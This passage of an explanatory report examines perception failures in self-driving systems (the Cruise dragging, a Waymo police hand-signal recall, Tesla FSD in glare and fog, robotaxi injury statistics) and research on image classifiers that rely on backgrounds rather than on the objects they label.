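Cruise told the public that a hit-and-run driver had launched the woman into the path of its car, which "unavoidably struck her". The company also said the car had accurately detected, classified and tracked both her and the Nissan before the first collision. Much of this is accurate. The crash would not have happened without the Nissan's driver, whom San Francisco police found most at fault, although they also cited the woman for a violation. The Cruise car did track her correctly until the Nissan hit her.

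But Cruise's summary is more flattering than Exponent's analysis. Exponent wrote only that contact may not have been avoidable. It also listed the car's failure to anticipate that the woman might enter its lane as a contributing factor, which Cruise left out of its statement. The praise for the car's tracking covers only the period up to the first collision, just before the tracking failed.

Koopman says the car behaved as if it had "forgotten" a pedestrian who had just been hit a few feet away. The strongest evidence for his account is that the car stopped tracking the pedestrian, accelerated again, and braked for an obstacle it had not identified. Its departure after the crash also supports him, because the software had recent data showing a pedestrian close by and did not use it to work out what the car might have hit.

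"Forgotten" describes the car's behaviour well, but it covers two separate failures. The software lost continuous track of the woman, though it still recognised a pedestrian intermittently until 0.3 seconds before impact. Nothing in the published analysis suggests that it ever registered that the Nissan had hit someone, and it could not have forgotten a collision it never registered. A better tracker would address only the first failure, because the second calls for software that can represent a collision between two other road users and predict that the victim will end up nearby.

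Koopman worked from the same redacted documents as everyone else, and one of his details is doubtful, though his main argument doesn't depend on it. He writes that the woman was at least partly on the Cruise car's bonnet before it ran her over. He cites interview notes from a remote operator, whom Quinn Emanuel could not interview to check. According to Exponent's video analysis, she was face down on the road 0.78 seconds before impact.

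Koopman quotes Cruise employees who described tracking a pedestrian through such an impact as "unrealistic" and an "insane hypothetical". A similar crash happened later, in August 2026, when a man in Dallas died after a car hit him and knocked him into a Waymo in the opposite lane, according to CBS News' *Man dies after being hit by car, causing him to hit Waymo* (2026). Westword's *Self-driving Waymo involved in crash in Denver, police say not at fault* seems to describe the same crash, and adds that the man's body struck the side of the robotaxi and that the Waymo was not considered at fault. Neither article suggests that the Waymo's software lost track of him. Such events are rare, but a company with thousands of cars on the road should expect them.

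Cruise's conduct after the crash is another reason to rely more on the technical record than on the company's statements. The law firm Quinn Emanuel found that more than 100 employees knew about the dragging before Cruise met regulators the next day. In those meetings, Cruise played or tried to play the full video, sometimes over a failing internet connection, but did not mention the dragging aloud to state and federal regulators. The firm found no proof that Cruise intended to mislead. California suspended Cruise's driverless permits on 24 October 2023, and in November the company recalled 950 cars and updated their software.

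### The officer behind the traffic

In the Waymo case, the software lost track of a police officer's instruction to stop. On 8 May 2026, one of the company's robotaxis approached a junction where police were directing traffic by hand. TecnoAndroid's *Waymo, doppio richiamo per 4.488 robotaxi*, an Italian news article, summarises Waymo's account to NHTSA. An officer signalled the car to stop, and it stopped at the line. Cross-traffic then temporarily hid the officer. When the junction looked clear, the car entered it and collided with a vehicle that came out from behind a large obstruction.

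Waymo filed recall 26E087 over this behaviour on 19 November 2026, and a separate recall over closed freeway lanes the same day. *Waymo Issues Two Important Safety Recalls On The Same Day* (Rivers, 2026) describes the defect as a failure to stay stopped for police hand signals. Recall 26E087 covers 4,488 vehicles with Waymo's fifth- and sixth-generation driving systems, apparently the whole US fleet.

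Waymo's public wording is softer, describing an improvement rather than a fault. The company said it had filed the recalls "to strengthen how the Waymo Driver navigates" such places, according to The Straits Times' *Waymo recalls self-driving cars over closed freeway lanes, manual traffic control*. The cars carried passengers for more than four months after the crash before Waymo began sending them a software update to fix the problem in mid-September. It finished the update on 6 November, two weeks before it announced the recall. The filing came late partly because NHTSA and Waymo had been discussing how robotaxis should handle manual traffic control, according to AutoSpies' *Waymo Recalls Its ENTIRE Robotaxi Fleet*.

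A crash report that Waymo submitted in May, available through NHTSA (2026), very probably concerns the same collision, although the public version omits the day and the street names. It places the crash in Austin, Texas, at 10:01 a.m. Waymo's westbound car stopped at a junction where police were directing traffic, waited for cross-traffic to clear and drove in. A southbound car was entering at the same time because an officer had directed it to. Waymo's car slowed to yield, and the two collided at the front corners. The report gives a speed of 8 mph. Nobody reported an injury, and both cars were towed.

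Early crash reports are a poor basis for deciding what went wrong inside the software. Waymo's May report does not mention that an officer had told its car to stop, or that the car had lost sight of the officer. Readers at the time would have concluded that the robotaxi stopped for cross-traffic and then misjudged a gap. Waymo filed the report within days and may not yet have known the cause. Cruise's first two written reports to NHTSA also omitted the most important fact, that the car had dragged a pedestrian.

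In March, The Texas Tribune (2026) had already listed ignoring police officers among the documented failures of self-driving vehicles in Austin, along with blocking traffic and illegally passing school buses.

### A lost person and a lost instruction

Cruise's software failed to track a body that was moving violently and was in view at least some of the time. The officer in the Waymo case was fully hidden for a while but presumably stayed in the same place, which should be easier for a tracker to handle. But tracking the officer behind the traffic would not have been enough. The system would also have had to store the officer's order and treat it as valid until someone cancelled it.

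An officer usually stops traffic on one road to let traffic on another through, and the vehicle that Waymo's car hit was hidden until late. The officer's signal was therefore probably the best available evidence that something was coming. Once the software no longer acted on that signal, the junction appeared safe to enter because it looked empty.

TecnoAndroid and AutoSpies write that the car in effect forgot the officer's signal. This is their interpretation, and other mechanisms, each needing a different repair, would produce the same behaviour. The software might have followed a hand signal only while it could detect the person giving it. It might have stored the signal with a time limit that ran out. Or the car might have stopped mainly for the cross-traffic, as the May report implies, so that the software never registered a lasting order.

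Exponent published the times at which Cruise's software gained and lost the woman's track, which makes it possible to rule out some explanations. The accounts of Waymo's filing omit how long the officer was hidden, whether the software still had a track of the officer, and whether the car asked Waymo's remote staff for help. They also cover only one crash, so nobody outside the company can tell how often its cars moved off against an officer's signal without hitting anything.

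Another recall involved cars that pulled away too early, but probably not because they had lost track of something. In NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (2025), Waymo disclosed that its cars sometimes stopped for a school bus and then set off while the bus still had its red lights flashing or its stop arm out. Waymo doesn't mention a blocked view. It does mention features meant to keep its cars from impeding buses, so the likelier cause is a rule that gave too much weight to getting out of the way.

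Waymo has not explained publicly what the hand-signal update changed. Dropping an officer's order too soon can cause crashes like the one in May, but a robotaxi that never drops the order will block the junction after the officer has left. The software has to recognise when the officer waves the car on, hands over to a colleague or leaves, possibly while a lorry blocks the view. The school-bus recall is a reason for caution about whether the new update works. According to The Straits Times, NHTSA opened an inquiry in November 2026 into whether that earlier fix had failed, because most of the school-bus violations happened after Waymo said it had installed it.

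## When do driving systems fail to see a pedestrian at all, and how often?

The sensors on the Uber and Cruise cars detected both women several seconds before the cars hit them. In other crashes, sun glare or fog may prevent the software from finding a person in the camera image, or a person may step out from behind a parked car when it is too late for the approaching car to stop.

### Tesla's cameras in glare, fog and dust

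Tesla's Full Self-Driving (FSD) software uses only cameras to detect what is on the road. Tesla began phasing out radar in mid-2021. A camera can show a pedestrian only if she differs in brightness or colour from what is behind her. Low sun can turn part of the image white, and fog or dust can scatter light until a pedestrian and the road behind her are nearly the same grey. The detector may then miss her entirely.

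Tesla therefore added a degradation detection system, which judges how well the cameras can see and should warn the driver early enough to take over when the view becomes too poor. NHTSA's *Information Request ID EA26002-01* (2026), a 24-question letter to Tesla, asks how many images of fog, glare and dust the company used to train two versions of this system, and how often each raised a false alarm. The question about training images suggests that at least part of the system is an image classifier. Recognising fog should be easier than finding a person in it, but engineers still have to decide how much fog should trigger a warning. If the system often warns drivers about harmless fog, they will learn to ignore it.

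NHTSA opened its inquiry into Tesla's Full Self-Driving in October 2024, after Tesla reported four crashes in sun glare, fog and airborne dust, according to ABC News' *US to probe Tesla's 'Full Self-Driving' system after pedestrian killed*. On 18 March 2026 it upgraded the inquiry to an engineering analysis, a more detailed stage that often precedes a recall. By then it had identified nine crashes, one of them fatal. NHTSA's *FSD Collisions in Reduced Roadway Visibility Conditions* (2026) reports that, in the crashes the agency reviewed, the system failed to recognise common conditions that impaired its cameras, or did not alert the driver until immediately before impact.

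Tesla's answers to NHTSA revealed additional crashes in similar conditions. In each, FSD had either lost track of a vehicle ahead or never detected it. NHTSA does not state how many there were, or whether its count of nine includes any of them. A car is much larger than a pedestrian, so haze that hides a car will very probably hide a pedestrian too.

The fatal crash happened on 28 November 2023 and killed a pedestrian. An article on the Egyptian news site El Balad, *وفاة رجل سبعيني في حادث تسلا تثير مخاوف جديدة بشأن القيادة الذاتية*, describes what is apparently the same crash. A Tesla in Arizona hit an elderly woman who was helping to direct traffic, and sun glare may have affected its front cameras. Her family sued Tesla and settled in June 2026. Tesla filed its crash report with NHTSA on 27 June 2024, seven months after her death, and began developing an update to the degradation detection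 system the next day.

Tesla told NHTSA that this update "may have affected" three of the nine crashes if the cars had had it at the time. This is a weak claim, because a slightly earlier warning could affect a crash without preventing it. By Tesla's own analysis, the update would not have helped in the other six. NHTSA is concerned that both the original system and the updated one fail to detect poor visibility or warn drivers properly.

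Tesla also announced a different remedy on an earnings call in April 2025, a "direct photon-counting" capability that it said eliminates the problem of glare. Presumably, the network uses the sensor's raw light readings instead of a processed picture, which could preserve detail that ordinary processing loses in bright areas. This seems less likely to help in thick fog or dust, where much of the light from a pedestrian never reaches the camera. As of March 2026, NHTSA did not know when Tesla had deployed the update or which cars had it.

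### Would radar have helped?

Jalopnik's *NHTSA Steps Up Investigation Into Tesla FSD In Low Visibility Conditions* quotes two reasons Elon Musk, Tesla's chief executive, gave for dropping radar. He said that cameras had become so good that radar added more noise than information, and that people drive with eyes and a brain, so cameras and a neural network should be enough.

Adding radar to cameras creates a real noise problem, because radar often returns echoes from bridges and signs, and the software has to resolve disagreements between the sensors. But people's ability to drive by sight is a weak argument for relying on cameras alone to detect pedestrians. People also crash in fog and glare, and a driver who cannot see usually knows it and slows down. Radar works well in fog, dust and bright sunlight. In Tempe, radar was the first of the Uber car's sensors to detect Elaine Herzberg, though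 the software then made poor use of the detection.

Tesla's files may contain better evidence. During the first phase of the inquiry, the company gave NHTSA a document titled "Radar Saves Us", which the agency considers particularly relevant to Tesla's understanding of the limits of a camera-only system. NHTSA has asked for the emails, test records and safety assessments behind it. The document is not public, and its title could refer to anything from a single test to a general argument, so it does not yet show that Tesla's engineers thought radar would have prevented these crashes.

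The agency is also asking about the "FSD Degraded" alert, which Tesla changed from red to yellow in 2024, when it also removed the chime. A silent yellow message is easier to miss, especially for an inattentive driver. In its letter, NHTSA lists 15 public statements by Tesla or Musk and asks whether each is accurate, including a post that FSD "can drive in whiteout conditions" and Musk's assurance that it "can operate in all conditions". The agency suggests that drivers in the nine crashes may not have known that their car had reached the limit of what it could detect.

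The investigation, EA26002, covers an estimated 3.2 million cars and includes six more recent incidents that may be related. NHTSA's *Memo Granting IR Response Extension Request for EA26002-01* (2026) gave Tesla until 23 September to answer eight of the questions, including those on "Radar Saves Us" and the details of each crash. By 5 December, NHTSA had not announced a recall or the end of the inquiry.

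Nobody can calculate a reliable rate from nine crashes among millions of cars. Tesla told NHTSA that gaps in its internal data and labelling had prevented it from identifying such crashes consistently, and the agency believes this could have led to under-reporting during parts of the period it examined. Hill and Parkinson (2026), in *Tesla Autopilot or FSD engaged in three more fatal crashes*, add that redactions in federal records limit what the public can learn about other deaths. Calculating a rate would also require knowing how many miles FSD has driven in glare, fog and dust. NHTSA has asked Tesla for its monthly mileage in each driving mode, but those figures would not show how many miles were driven in these conditions.

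### A child in Santa Monica

At about 8:30 a.m. on 23 January 2026, a Waymo robotaxi hit a nine-year-old girl near an elementary school in Santa Monica, California. The morning was clear and dry. The car had just dropped off a passenger, turned left from a stop sign and headed north at 17 mph. Five vehicles were queuing in the opposite lane. The girl got out of the fifth and ran across the road between that vehicle and a Chevrolet Suburban, which blocked the robotaxi's view of her. The car braked and struck her near its right headlight. She had minor injuries and did not need an ambulance.

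This account comes from the NTSB's preliminary report, *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Collision with Student Pedestrian* (2026), which gives no impact speed. The Board has not yet determined a cause. According to Waymo's *A commitment to transparency and road safety* (2026), the software detected the girl as soon as she began to emerge, and the car slowed from about 17 mph to under 6 mph before it hit her. Waymo estimates, using a model, that a fully attentive human driver would have hit her at about 14 mph. If these numbers are right, the robotaxi hit her with less than a fifth of the energy of the modeled human driver's car, since energy rises with the square of speed.

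Waymo's comparison covers only what happens after the child appears. In its published method, the imaginary human driver behaves as the robotaxi did until the conflict starts, so here the human presumably also arrives at 17 mph. A careful driver who saw children, a crossing guard and a line of stopped cars might have been going more slowly. Braking distance rises with the square of speed, so slowing from 17 to 6 mph takes as much distance as stopping from about 16 mph at the same rate of braking. At 15 mph, the car would probably have stopped just short of her.

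NHTSA's inquiry, *Waymo AV striking a child in the area of a school* (2026), focuses on whether the car showed appropriate caution near a school at drop-off time. The car hit the girl in a 25 mph zone, about 40 feet after a 15 mph zone ended. Santa Monica Next's *NTSB Offers Initial Assessment of Waymo Crash Near Grant Elementary* concludes that the car was likely speeding moments before. That is possible, but the car was pulling away from a turn and could have passed 15 mph after it left the slower zone. Neither NHTSA nor the NTSB has published the car's speed at the boundary. Both inquiries were still open in November, according to The Straits Times.

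No sensor on the car could have detected the girl while the Suburban blocked the view, so better detection would have helped little. The driving system needed to account for the chance that a child might run out from between two stopped vehicles outside a school.

### A man on the freeway in Vallejo

The second case is much less certain. At about 2:35 a.m. on 22 October 2026, a Tesla travelling at about 70 mph hit and killed a 71-year-old man who was walking across Interstate 80 in Vallejo, California. The Los Angeles Times' *Self-driving Tesla hits and kills 71-year-old pedestrian on California freeway* summarises the California Highway Patrol's preliminary review of the car's video, which shows him walking from the right shoulder towards the central divide. The car braked and swerved left, but its right front corner struck him. At least one other vehicle then appears to have hit him as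 he lay in the road, and its driver did not stop.

The evidence that the car was "self-driving", as the newspaper's headline calls it, is the driver's statement that FSD was on. It is unclear from the public accounts whether the software or the driver braked and steered. If the driver did, the video is no evidence that the software had detected the man.

According to CBS News' *Pedestrian killed in overnight crash on I-80 in Vallejo*, the Tesla was in the second lane from the left. If the man had already crossed two lanes at a normal walking pace, he had been on the road for about five seconds, during which the car covered more than 500 feet. Hard braking from 70 mph takes about 200 feet on a dry road, plus the distance travelled before the brakes engage. In that case, a system that recognised him early could have stopped the car in time, but at night the headlights may not have reached him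 until much later. The car's logs could settle this, but nobody has published them.

The crash also fits poorly with NHTSA's visibility inquiry, which defines reduced visibility as a condition that the car cannot clear for itself. The agency gives darkness as an example of a condition that headlights may clear. Investigators are therefore not studying ordinary nights, although controlled tests suggest that darkness is a problem for many cars.

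### Tests by age, skin colour, light and clothing

In *Dark-Skin Individuals Are at More Risk on the Street* (2023), Li, Chen and colleagues tested eight pedestrian detectors on 8,311 street images to find out whether they miss some groups of people more often. The researchers labelled the people in the images by age, sex and, where they could tell, skin tone. Detection rates were about 20 percentage points lower for children than for adults, and 7.5 points lower for people with darker skin than for people with lighter skin. The difference between men and women was about one point.

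The age gap has held up better than the skin-tone gap that gave the original paper its title. The journal version, *Bias Behind the Wheel* (2024), again reported that detectors missed children about 20 percentage points more often than adults, but its summary no longer gave an overall gap for skin tone. The skin-tone comparison was always based on less data, with about 3,500 labels against 20,000 for age. Children are smaller, so they occupy fewer pixels, which probably explains part of the age gap.

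These were research detectors working on single photographs, and carmakers do not publish equivalent figures for their own. A car on the road gets many images of the same child each second, and often lidar or radar readings as well, so a 20-point gap on photographs does not imply an equal gap in crashes. Carmakers still have a reason to test children separately, because an average over all pedestrians would hide the difference.

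Some cars have automatic emergency braking that detects pedestrians and applies the brakes when the human driver fails to. In *Effects of automatic emergency braking systems on pedestrian crash risk* (2022), Jessica Cicchino of the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), a research group that US insurers fund, compared the crash records of cars with and without this system. Cars with it had 27 per cent fewer pedestrian crashes overall, but she found no benefit on dark roads without street lighting.

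For *High-visibility clothing may thwart pedestrian crash prevention sensors*, published in January 2025, IIHS engineers drove three 2023 models at 25 mph towards an adult dummy crossing the road at night. They varied the dummy's clothes and the street lighting. The Honda CR-V hit the dummy in 84 per cent of runs and the Mazda CX-5 in 88 per cent, while the Subaru Forester avoided it in all runs but one. Reflective material, which makes a person easier for human drivers to see, seemed to make the Honda and the Mazda less likely to brake. The people most likely to wear it are road workers and others who have to stand in traffic.

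Three cars are too few to represent the whole market, but the Forester shows that a car on general sale can pass this test. Its result also complicates the argument over Tesla's cameras, because the Subaru detects pedestrians with two cameras, while the Honda and the Mazda each combine a camera with radar. Radar may well help in fog, but adding it does not by itself make a car brake for people at night.

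### How often robotaxis injure pedestrians

None of these tests measures how often cars on the road fail to detect pedestrians. When a system fails to detect a pedestrian but the car doesn't hit her, usually nobody outside the company finds out. The public can count only crashes, and that count includes crashes caused by wrong forecasts or late braking, as well as collisions that no driver could have avoided.

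Waymo has the best data on crashes. Waymo (2026) reported in September that across 270 million miles its cars had 93 per cent fewer crashes that injured pedestrians than human drivers would have had. Waymo says its earlier analysis of 56.7 million miles, which the journal *Traffic Injury Prevention* accepted after peer review, found a 92 per cent reduction.

Waymo calculates its crash rate by dividing the number of its crashes, including those that were someone else's fault, by the miles its cars drove without a human driver. For the human rate, it uses police-reported crashes on surface streets in the cities where it operates and adds an estimate of unreported crashes.

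The percentages are based on small numbers of crashes. An earlier edition of the Waymo data gives the reduction in pedestrian injury crashes as 93 per cent, or 87 fewer crashes, which implies about 94 for human drivers and about seven for Waymo. A standard 95 per cent interval for a count of seven runs from about three to fourteen, which would put the reduction between about 85 and 97 per cent. The exact figure is uncertain, but chance cannot plausibly explain a gap this large.

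It is a fair objection that Waymo is evaluating its own cars, and its adjustment for unreported crashes could bias the result. *Rise of the machines* (Teoh, Kidd and Riexinger, 2026), an IIHS study that has not yet been peer reviewed, cites an estimate that US drivers fail to report about a third of injury crashes to the police. On that estimate, removing the adjustment would lower the expected crashes from 94 to about 63, and the reduction would still be close to 90 per cent.

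Teoh and colleagues also made their own comparison, in which they filtered out minor robotaxi incidents. Robotaxi companies have had to report even trivial contacts, so the researchers read the descriptions of 977 incidents from 2021 to 2024 and judged whether a reasonable person would have called the police. After excluding events such as those on private property, they judged that only 22 per cent of the remaining incidents met that standard. Among the remaining incidents involving pedestrians, the figure was 15 per cent. On this basis, Waymo's driverless cars had 68 per cent fewer crashes of all types per mile than human drivers in the same areas and years.

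That figure is consistent with Waymo's 93 per cent because it includes minor crashes and those in which another driver hit the robotaxi from behind, which even a careful robotaxi can do little to prevent. The judgements about each incident are subjective, but the researchers had no stake in Waymo's success, and their result still strongly favours the robotaxis.

Analysts also object to the comparison itself because Waymo drives on roads it has mapped in advance (Quartz, 2026). Both studies leave freeways out of the human figures, which partly addresses this. But Teoh and colleagues could not match the time of day or the type of vehicle, and the human average includes drunk drivers and old cars without automatic braking. A sober driver in a new car would be harder to beat. For a city deciding whether to allow robotaxis, the average driver is still a reasonable standard, since that is who its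 pedestrians face now.

The results apply only to Waymo, so a low injury rate in them cannot offset the crashes of other systems. Other robotaxi companies publish few or no mileage figures, and Tesla's FSD uses different sensors, has a human supervisor and drives on a much wider range of roads.

### Why one death cannot settle the comparison

American drivers kill roughly 7,000 pedestrians a year over about 3.2 trillion miles, or about one for every 450 million miles, though the rate in cities will differ. A robotaxi fleet exactly as dangerous as the average driver would kill, on average, about 0.6 pedestrians in 270 million miles, and would have a 55 per cent chance of killing none. A fleet twice as safe would still have about a one in four chance of killing at least one.

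A single death is therefore consistent with a fleet that is safer than human drivers or one that is more dangerous. The count also depends on which deaths investigators include. A tally that ignores fault would include the man in Dallas whom another car knocked into a Waymo in August, but his death is weak evidence of whether the robotaxi could detect pedestrians.

One case can still prove that a design has a fault. Uber's rule of discarding an object's past positions would have been a defect whatever the fleet's safety record. But measuring how often a fault kills takes a great deal of driving. To show with 95 per cent confidence that its rate of pedestrian deaths is below the national one, a fleet would have to drive about 1.35 billion miles without a pedestrian death, five times Waymo's total in September. Its software would change many times over that distance, so the early miles would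 test a different system from the later ones.

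## Do image classifiers recognise the dog or the grass behind it?

The NTSB's reports do not establish whether Uber's classifier relied on crosswalks to recognise pedestrians. Researchers can test for this kind of reliance directly with still images, and the classifiers they tested between 2018 and 2023 used both the animal and its surroundings. These measurements are more reliable than the stories that made the problem famous.

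### Huskies, wolves and snow

The best-known example of a classifier relying on the background was created deliberately. *Why Should I Trust You?* (Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin, 2016) introduced LIME, a method for explaining a classifier's answers. LIME hides different patches of a picture, records how the score for a label changes, and highlights the patches that mattered most. To test whether such explanations help people spot a bad classifier, the researchers trained a simple one on 20 photographs, chosen so that every wolf had snow behind it and no husky did. On 60 more photographs, it labelled the animal "wolf" if there was snow or a light area at the bottom, and "husky" otherwise, regardless of the animal's colour or pose.

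They then showed ten of its answers to 27 graduate students who had taken a machine-learning course. Eight answers were correct, and in the other two the classifier had called a wolf without snow a husky and a husky on snow a wolf. Ten students trusted the classifier to work in the real world, and 12 mentioned snow or the background as something it might be using. After the students saw the same pictures with LIME's highlighting, only three still trusted it and 25 mentioned the snow.

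The highlighting probably helped, but the paper describes no comparison group that answered twice without it, so a second look may explain part of the change. Nearly half of the students had already thought of snow before they saw the highlighting. The experiment cannot show how often ordinary training produces a classifier that relies on snow, because the researchers chose photographs in which snow separated the two animals perfectly.

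### Blurred backgrounds, tanks and bubbles

*Fears about robot overlords are (perhaps) premature*, in The Christian Science Monitor, recounts a story from a 2019 book by Melanie Mitchell, a computer scientist at Portland State University. A graduate student trained a network to sort photographs by whether they contained an animal. It seemed to work, but it was putting pictures with blurry backgrounds in the animal group. Nature photographers usually focus on the animal, which blurs the background, while landscapes without animals tend to be sharp throughout. The student was Will Landecker, whose 2014 dissertation, *Interpretable Machine Learning and Sparse Coding for Computer Vision*, reviews methods for explaining a classifier's predictions. Because nobody planned the shortcut, this is better evidence than the husky classifier that ordinary photographs can mislead a network, though the newspaper's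 summary gives no error rates.

The story of the tank-detecting neural network is probably untrue. In a common version, the US Army trained a network to find tanks among trees. It passed its first tests but failed on new photographs, because the pictures with tanks came from cloudy days and those without came from sunny days. *The Neural Net Tank Urban Legend*, an online essay, collects many versions, which differ on the decade, the country, the number of photographs and even which pictures were taken on cloudy days. None can be traced to a report of the experiment. The philosopher Hubert Dreyfus and his brother Stuart called the story a "legend" in a 1992 article, but Hubert dropped that word in his book of the same year.

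The story most likely began with a question from the audience at a talk. The computer scientist Edward Fredkin recalled hearing a talk in the early 1960s about a network that detected tanks, and suggesting that it had only learned to tell bright pictures from dim ones. Nobody seems to have confirmed this. The essay concludes that the research was probably by Laveen Kanal and N. C. Randall. Their processing removed overall brightness from the pictures, so their system may not have been able to make this mistake. A little doubt remains because the Army classified the project's final reports.

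The essay also quotes Thomas Dietterich, a machine-learning researcher, on a similar error in his own classifier. He had student workers photograph 54 classes of insects in alcohol, one class at a time. Bubbles formed in the alcohol in different patterns on different days. The classifier did surprisingly well, but a heat map revealed that it was using the bubbles and ignoring the insects. Photographing the specimens in random order would have prevented this.

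### Did any classifier take grass for a dog?

There does not seem to be a documented case of a classifier recognising the grass instead of the dog. A 2017 article by Evgeniy Nikolaychuk describes a network that learned to look for snow behind wolves and grass behind dogs. *The Neural Net Tank Urban Legend* traces this to the husky experiment, which Nikolaychuk apparently misremembered. In that experiment, Ribeiro and colleagues required only that the husky pictures contain no snow. The dog on grass is therefore a teaching example, although classifiers can learn to rely on backgrounds.

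An image-labelling system has tagged sheep in grassy scenes where none were visible. Janelle Shane, who writes about strange AI mistakes, gave landscape photographs to Microsoft Azure's computer-vision service. In Nautilus' *This Neural Net Hallucinates Sheep*, she reports that it tagged sheep in every picture of a certain kind of treeless, grassy scene, including one that she had searched closely without finding any. Geirhos and colleagues cite the same kind of error, a grass landscape captioned as a "herd of grazing sheep", as an example of a shortcut. These few pictures don't show how often the error occurs.

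The evidence for another favourite example, the cow on the beach, is also thin. It comes from a figure in *Recognition in Terra Incognita* (Beery, Van Horn and Perona, 2018) showing the labels that a commercial service, ClarifAI, gave three photographs. The service labelled cows in a pasture "cow" with a confidence of 0.99. For two pictures of cows by the sea, its top five labels did not include "cow", though they included "mammal" for one of them. *Spurious Features Everywhere* (Neuhaus, Augustin and colleagues, 2023) attributes this failure to the missing grass. That is plausible, but the three photographs also show different animals from different angles, so they cannot establish the cause.

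### The same animals in front of a new camera

The rest of the paper by Beery and colleagues measures how well a classifier recognises animals in places it was not trained on. They used pictures from camera traps, which biologists fix in one place to photograph anything warm or moving that passes. A camera's background therefore hardly changes, and no photographer chooses the shot. The researchers used 57,868 pictures from 20 locations in the American Southwest. They trained a classifier to recognise 15 kinds of animal in pictures from ten of the locations, then tested it on pictures taken at those ten locations on other days and on pictures from nine new locations.

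The classifier mislabelled 19 per cent of the animal pictures from familiar locations and 41 per cent of those from new ones. When the researchers trained and tested on pictures cropped to the animal, the error rates fell by about half, to 8 and 20 per cent. Cropping helped partly by removing scenery and probably also by making small animals larger in the picture. But the error rate was still more than twice as high at new locations, so scenery far from the animal cannot fully explain the difference.

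Both tests used the same region and species, with the species in similar proportions, but the camera's angle, its type and the lighting were not held constant. The paper's examples of mistakes include a bobcat labelled as a cat and another, in an unusual pose, labelled as a raccoon, and neither mistake has an obvious connection with the background. The experiment therefore measures how much worse a classifier performs in a new place, and background accounts for only part of that drop.

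Training on more pictures from the same places helped little. On cropped pictures from new locations, accuracy rose only from 80.6 per cent with a quarter of the training images to 83.4 per cent with all of them. Detection carried over to new locations better than classification did. Without using neighbouring frames, the detectors' average precision, a score out of 100, fell only from about 77 to 71. Beery, Morris and Yang (2019), in *Efficient Pipeline for Camera Trap Image Review*, therefore proposed using a general animal detector first and then training a classifier on a small set of labelled pictures from the new region. Researchers still use the 2018 pictures to test wildlife models, as in *WildIng* (2026).

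### Swapping, masking and keeping only the background

In *Noise or Signal* (2020), Xiao, Engstrom and colleagues isolated the effect of the background using pictures from ImageNet, a collection of more than a million labelled photographs that was the standard test for classifiers in the 2010s. They grouped some of its labels into nine broad classes, including dog, bird, insect and vehicle, then cut out the object in each test picture and pasted it onto the background of another.

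The table gives the percentage that ResNet-50, a widely used network, classified correctly. Guessing would score 11 per cent.

| Test picture | Network trained on the nine classes | Network trained on all of ImageNet |
|---|---|---|
| Original | 96.3 | 96.2 |
| Object on a background from the same class | 89.9 | 82.3 |
| Object on a background from a random class | 75.6 | 76.3 |
| Background only, with the object covered | 43.6 | 17.8 |

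The same-class backgrounds serve as a control, because cutting and pasting leaves rough edges that can cause errors even when the new background suits the object. The network trained on all of ImageNet was 14 points less accurate on these control images than on the original pictures, and it lost only 6 more points when the backgrounds came from random classes. Without the control, a researcher would have attributed the full 20-point drop to misleading backgrounds. Across all the networks in the study, the gap between same-class and random backgrounds ranged from 6 to 22 points.

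Networks that Xiao and colleagues trained only on image backgrounds correctly classified 40 to 50 per cent of ordinary pictures. MIT EECS's *Nonsense can make sense to machine-learning models* describes a network that classified traffic lights and street signs from specific backgrounds, edges or patterns of sky, regardless of what else was in the image.

A mask can reveal the class of the object it covers. A black patch in the shape of a dog still shows the dog's outline. Xiao and colleagues also covered objects with rectangles, but the size of a rectangle is also a clue to the class. A network they had trained only on objects against black scored about 23 per cent on these background-only pictures, twice the rate for guessing. The reverse test removes the scenery and keeps the object. *How Far Is Too Far?* (2026) still uses this test as a control, placing cut-out objects on plain black,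 plain white or random noise.

Xiao and colleagues also estimated that one network needed the background to classify about 35 per cent of the pictures correctly, meaning that it was right on the whole picture and wrong when the object had a random background. Pasting the objects onto new backgrounds presumably caused some of those errors. They also found that 87.5 per cent of objects had at least one background that made the network answer with the background's class. This is a worst case, found by trying many backgrounds for each object, so it is a poor guide to how the network handles a typical photograph.

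The study also found that networks with higher ImageNet scores were better at extracting information from backgrounds but generally lost less accuracy when backgrounds were misleading.

### Four breeds of dog in six places

In *Spawrious*, Lynch, Dovonon and colleagues (2023) avoided rough edges by generating whole pictures with Stable Diffusion, a program that makes images from text. Their benchmark contains about 152,000 pictures of bulldogs, dachshunds, Labradors and corgis in six settings (beach, desert, dirt, jungle, mountain and snow), none of which is grass.

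During training, each breed usually appears in one setting. In one version, 97 per cent of the Labradors in one part of the training data and 87 per cent in the other are on snow, and no other breed is. The remaining 3 and 13 per cent are on a beach, as are the same shares of each other breed. In the test pictures, every dachshund is on snow and every Labrador is in a desert.

A ResNet-50 with ordinary training got 71 per cent of these test pictures right. The networks in the study scored 98 to 99 per cent on new pictures with the training backgrounds, and guessing would score 25 per cent. In another version, where two breeds swapped a pair of backgrounds with the other two, the ResNet-50 scored 53 per cent.

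The pattern of errors is stronger evidence than the lower scores. In the version with dachshunds on snow, the most common error was to call a dachshund a Labrador, the breed that had appeared on snow in training. Unfamiliar pictures alone might lower accuracy, but they would not push the errors towards that breed.

The researchers used equal numbers of pictures for each breed and chose fur colour, pose and time of day from the same lists. They could not fully control what the image generator produced. Their automatic check looked for words such as "dog" in a computer-written caption, so it may not have caught pictures of dachshunds that did not look much like dachshunds. They also selected the combinations of breed and setting partly by how badly an ordinary classifier did on them, so the scores show only how far accuracy can fall.

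### Hummingbirds without hummingbirds

A test can also use real, unedited photographs that contain the suspected cue but not the object. To find such cues, Neuhaus and colleagues used software to pick out, for each of ImageNet's 1,000 classes, ten visual patterns that raised a network's score. A researcher then spent about 13 hours searching all the patterns for ones that showed something other than the object. After a second person checked the results, 322 spurious features remained, in 230 classes.

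The team then searched a separate collection of nine million photographs, and in some cases Flickr, for pictures that contained the cue but not the object. Four classifiers labelled bird feeders "hummingbird", graffiti "freight car" and eucalyptus leaves "koala". They applied "hummingbird" even to feeders with bees on them, although "bee" was an available label. A feeder was clearly visible in only about 15 per cent of the hummingbird training pictures, so a cue does not have to appear in most pictures of a class to cause these errors.

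For each of 100 features, the team collected 75 photographs that showed the feature without the object itself, and tested how well classifiers separated them from real pictures of the class. For hummingbirds, the measure is the probability that a picture of the bird gets a higher "hummingbird" score than a picture with only a feeder. A perfect classifier would get 1, and one that could not tell the two apart would get 0.5. Typical strong classifiers trained only on ImageNet averaged 0.80 to 0.88. Those first trained on a larger version of ImageNet, with about 21,000 classes, averaged 0.89 to 0.92.

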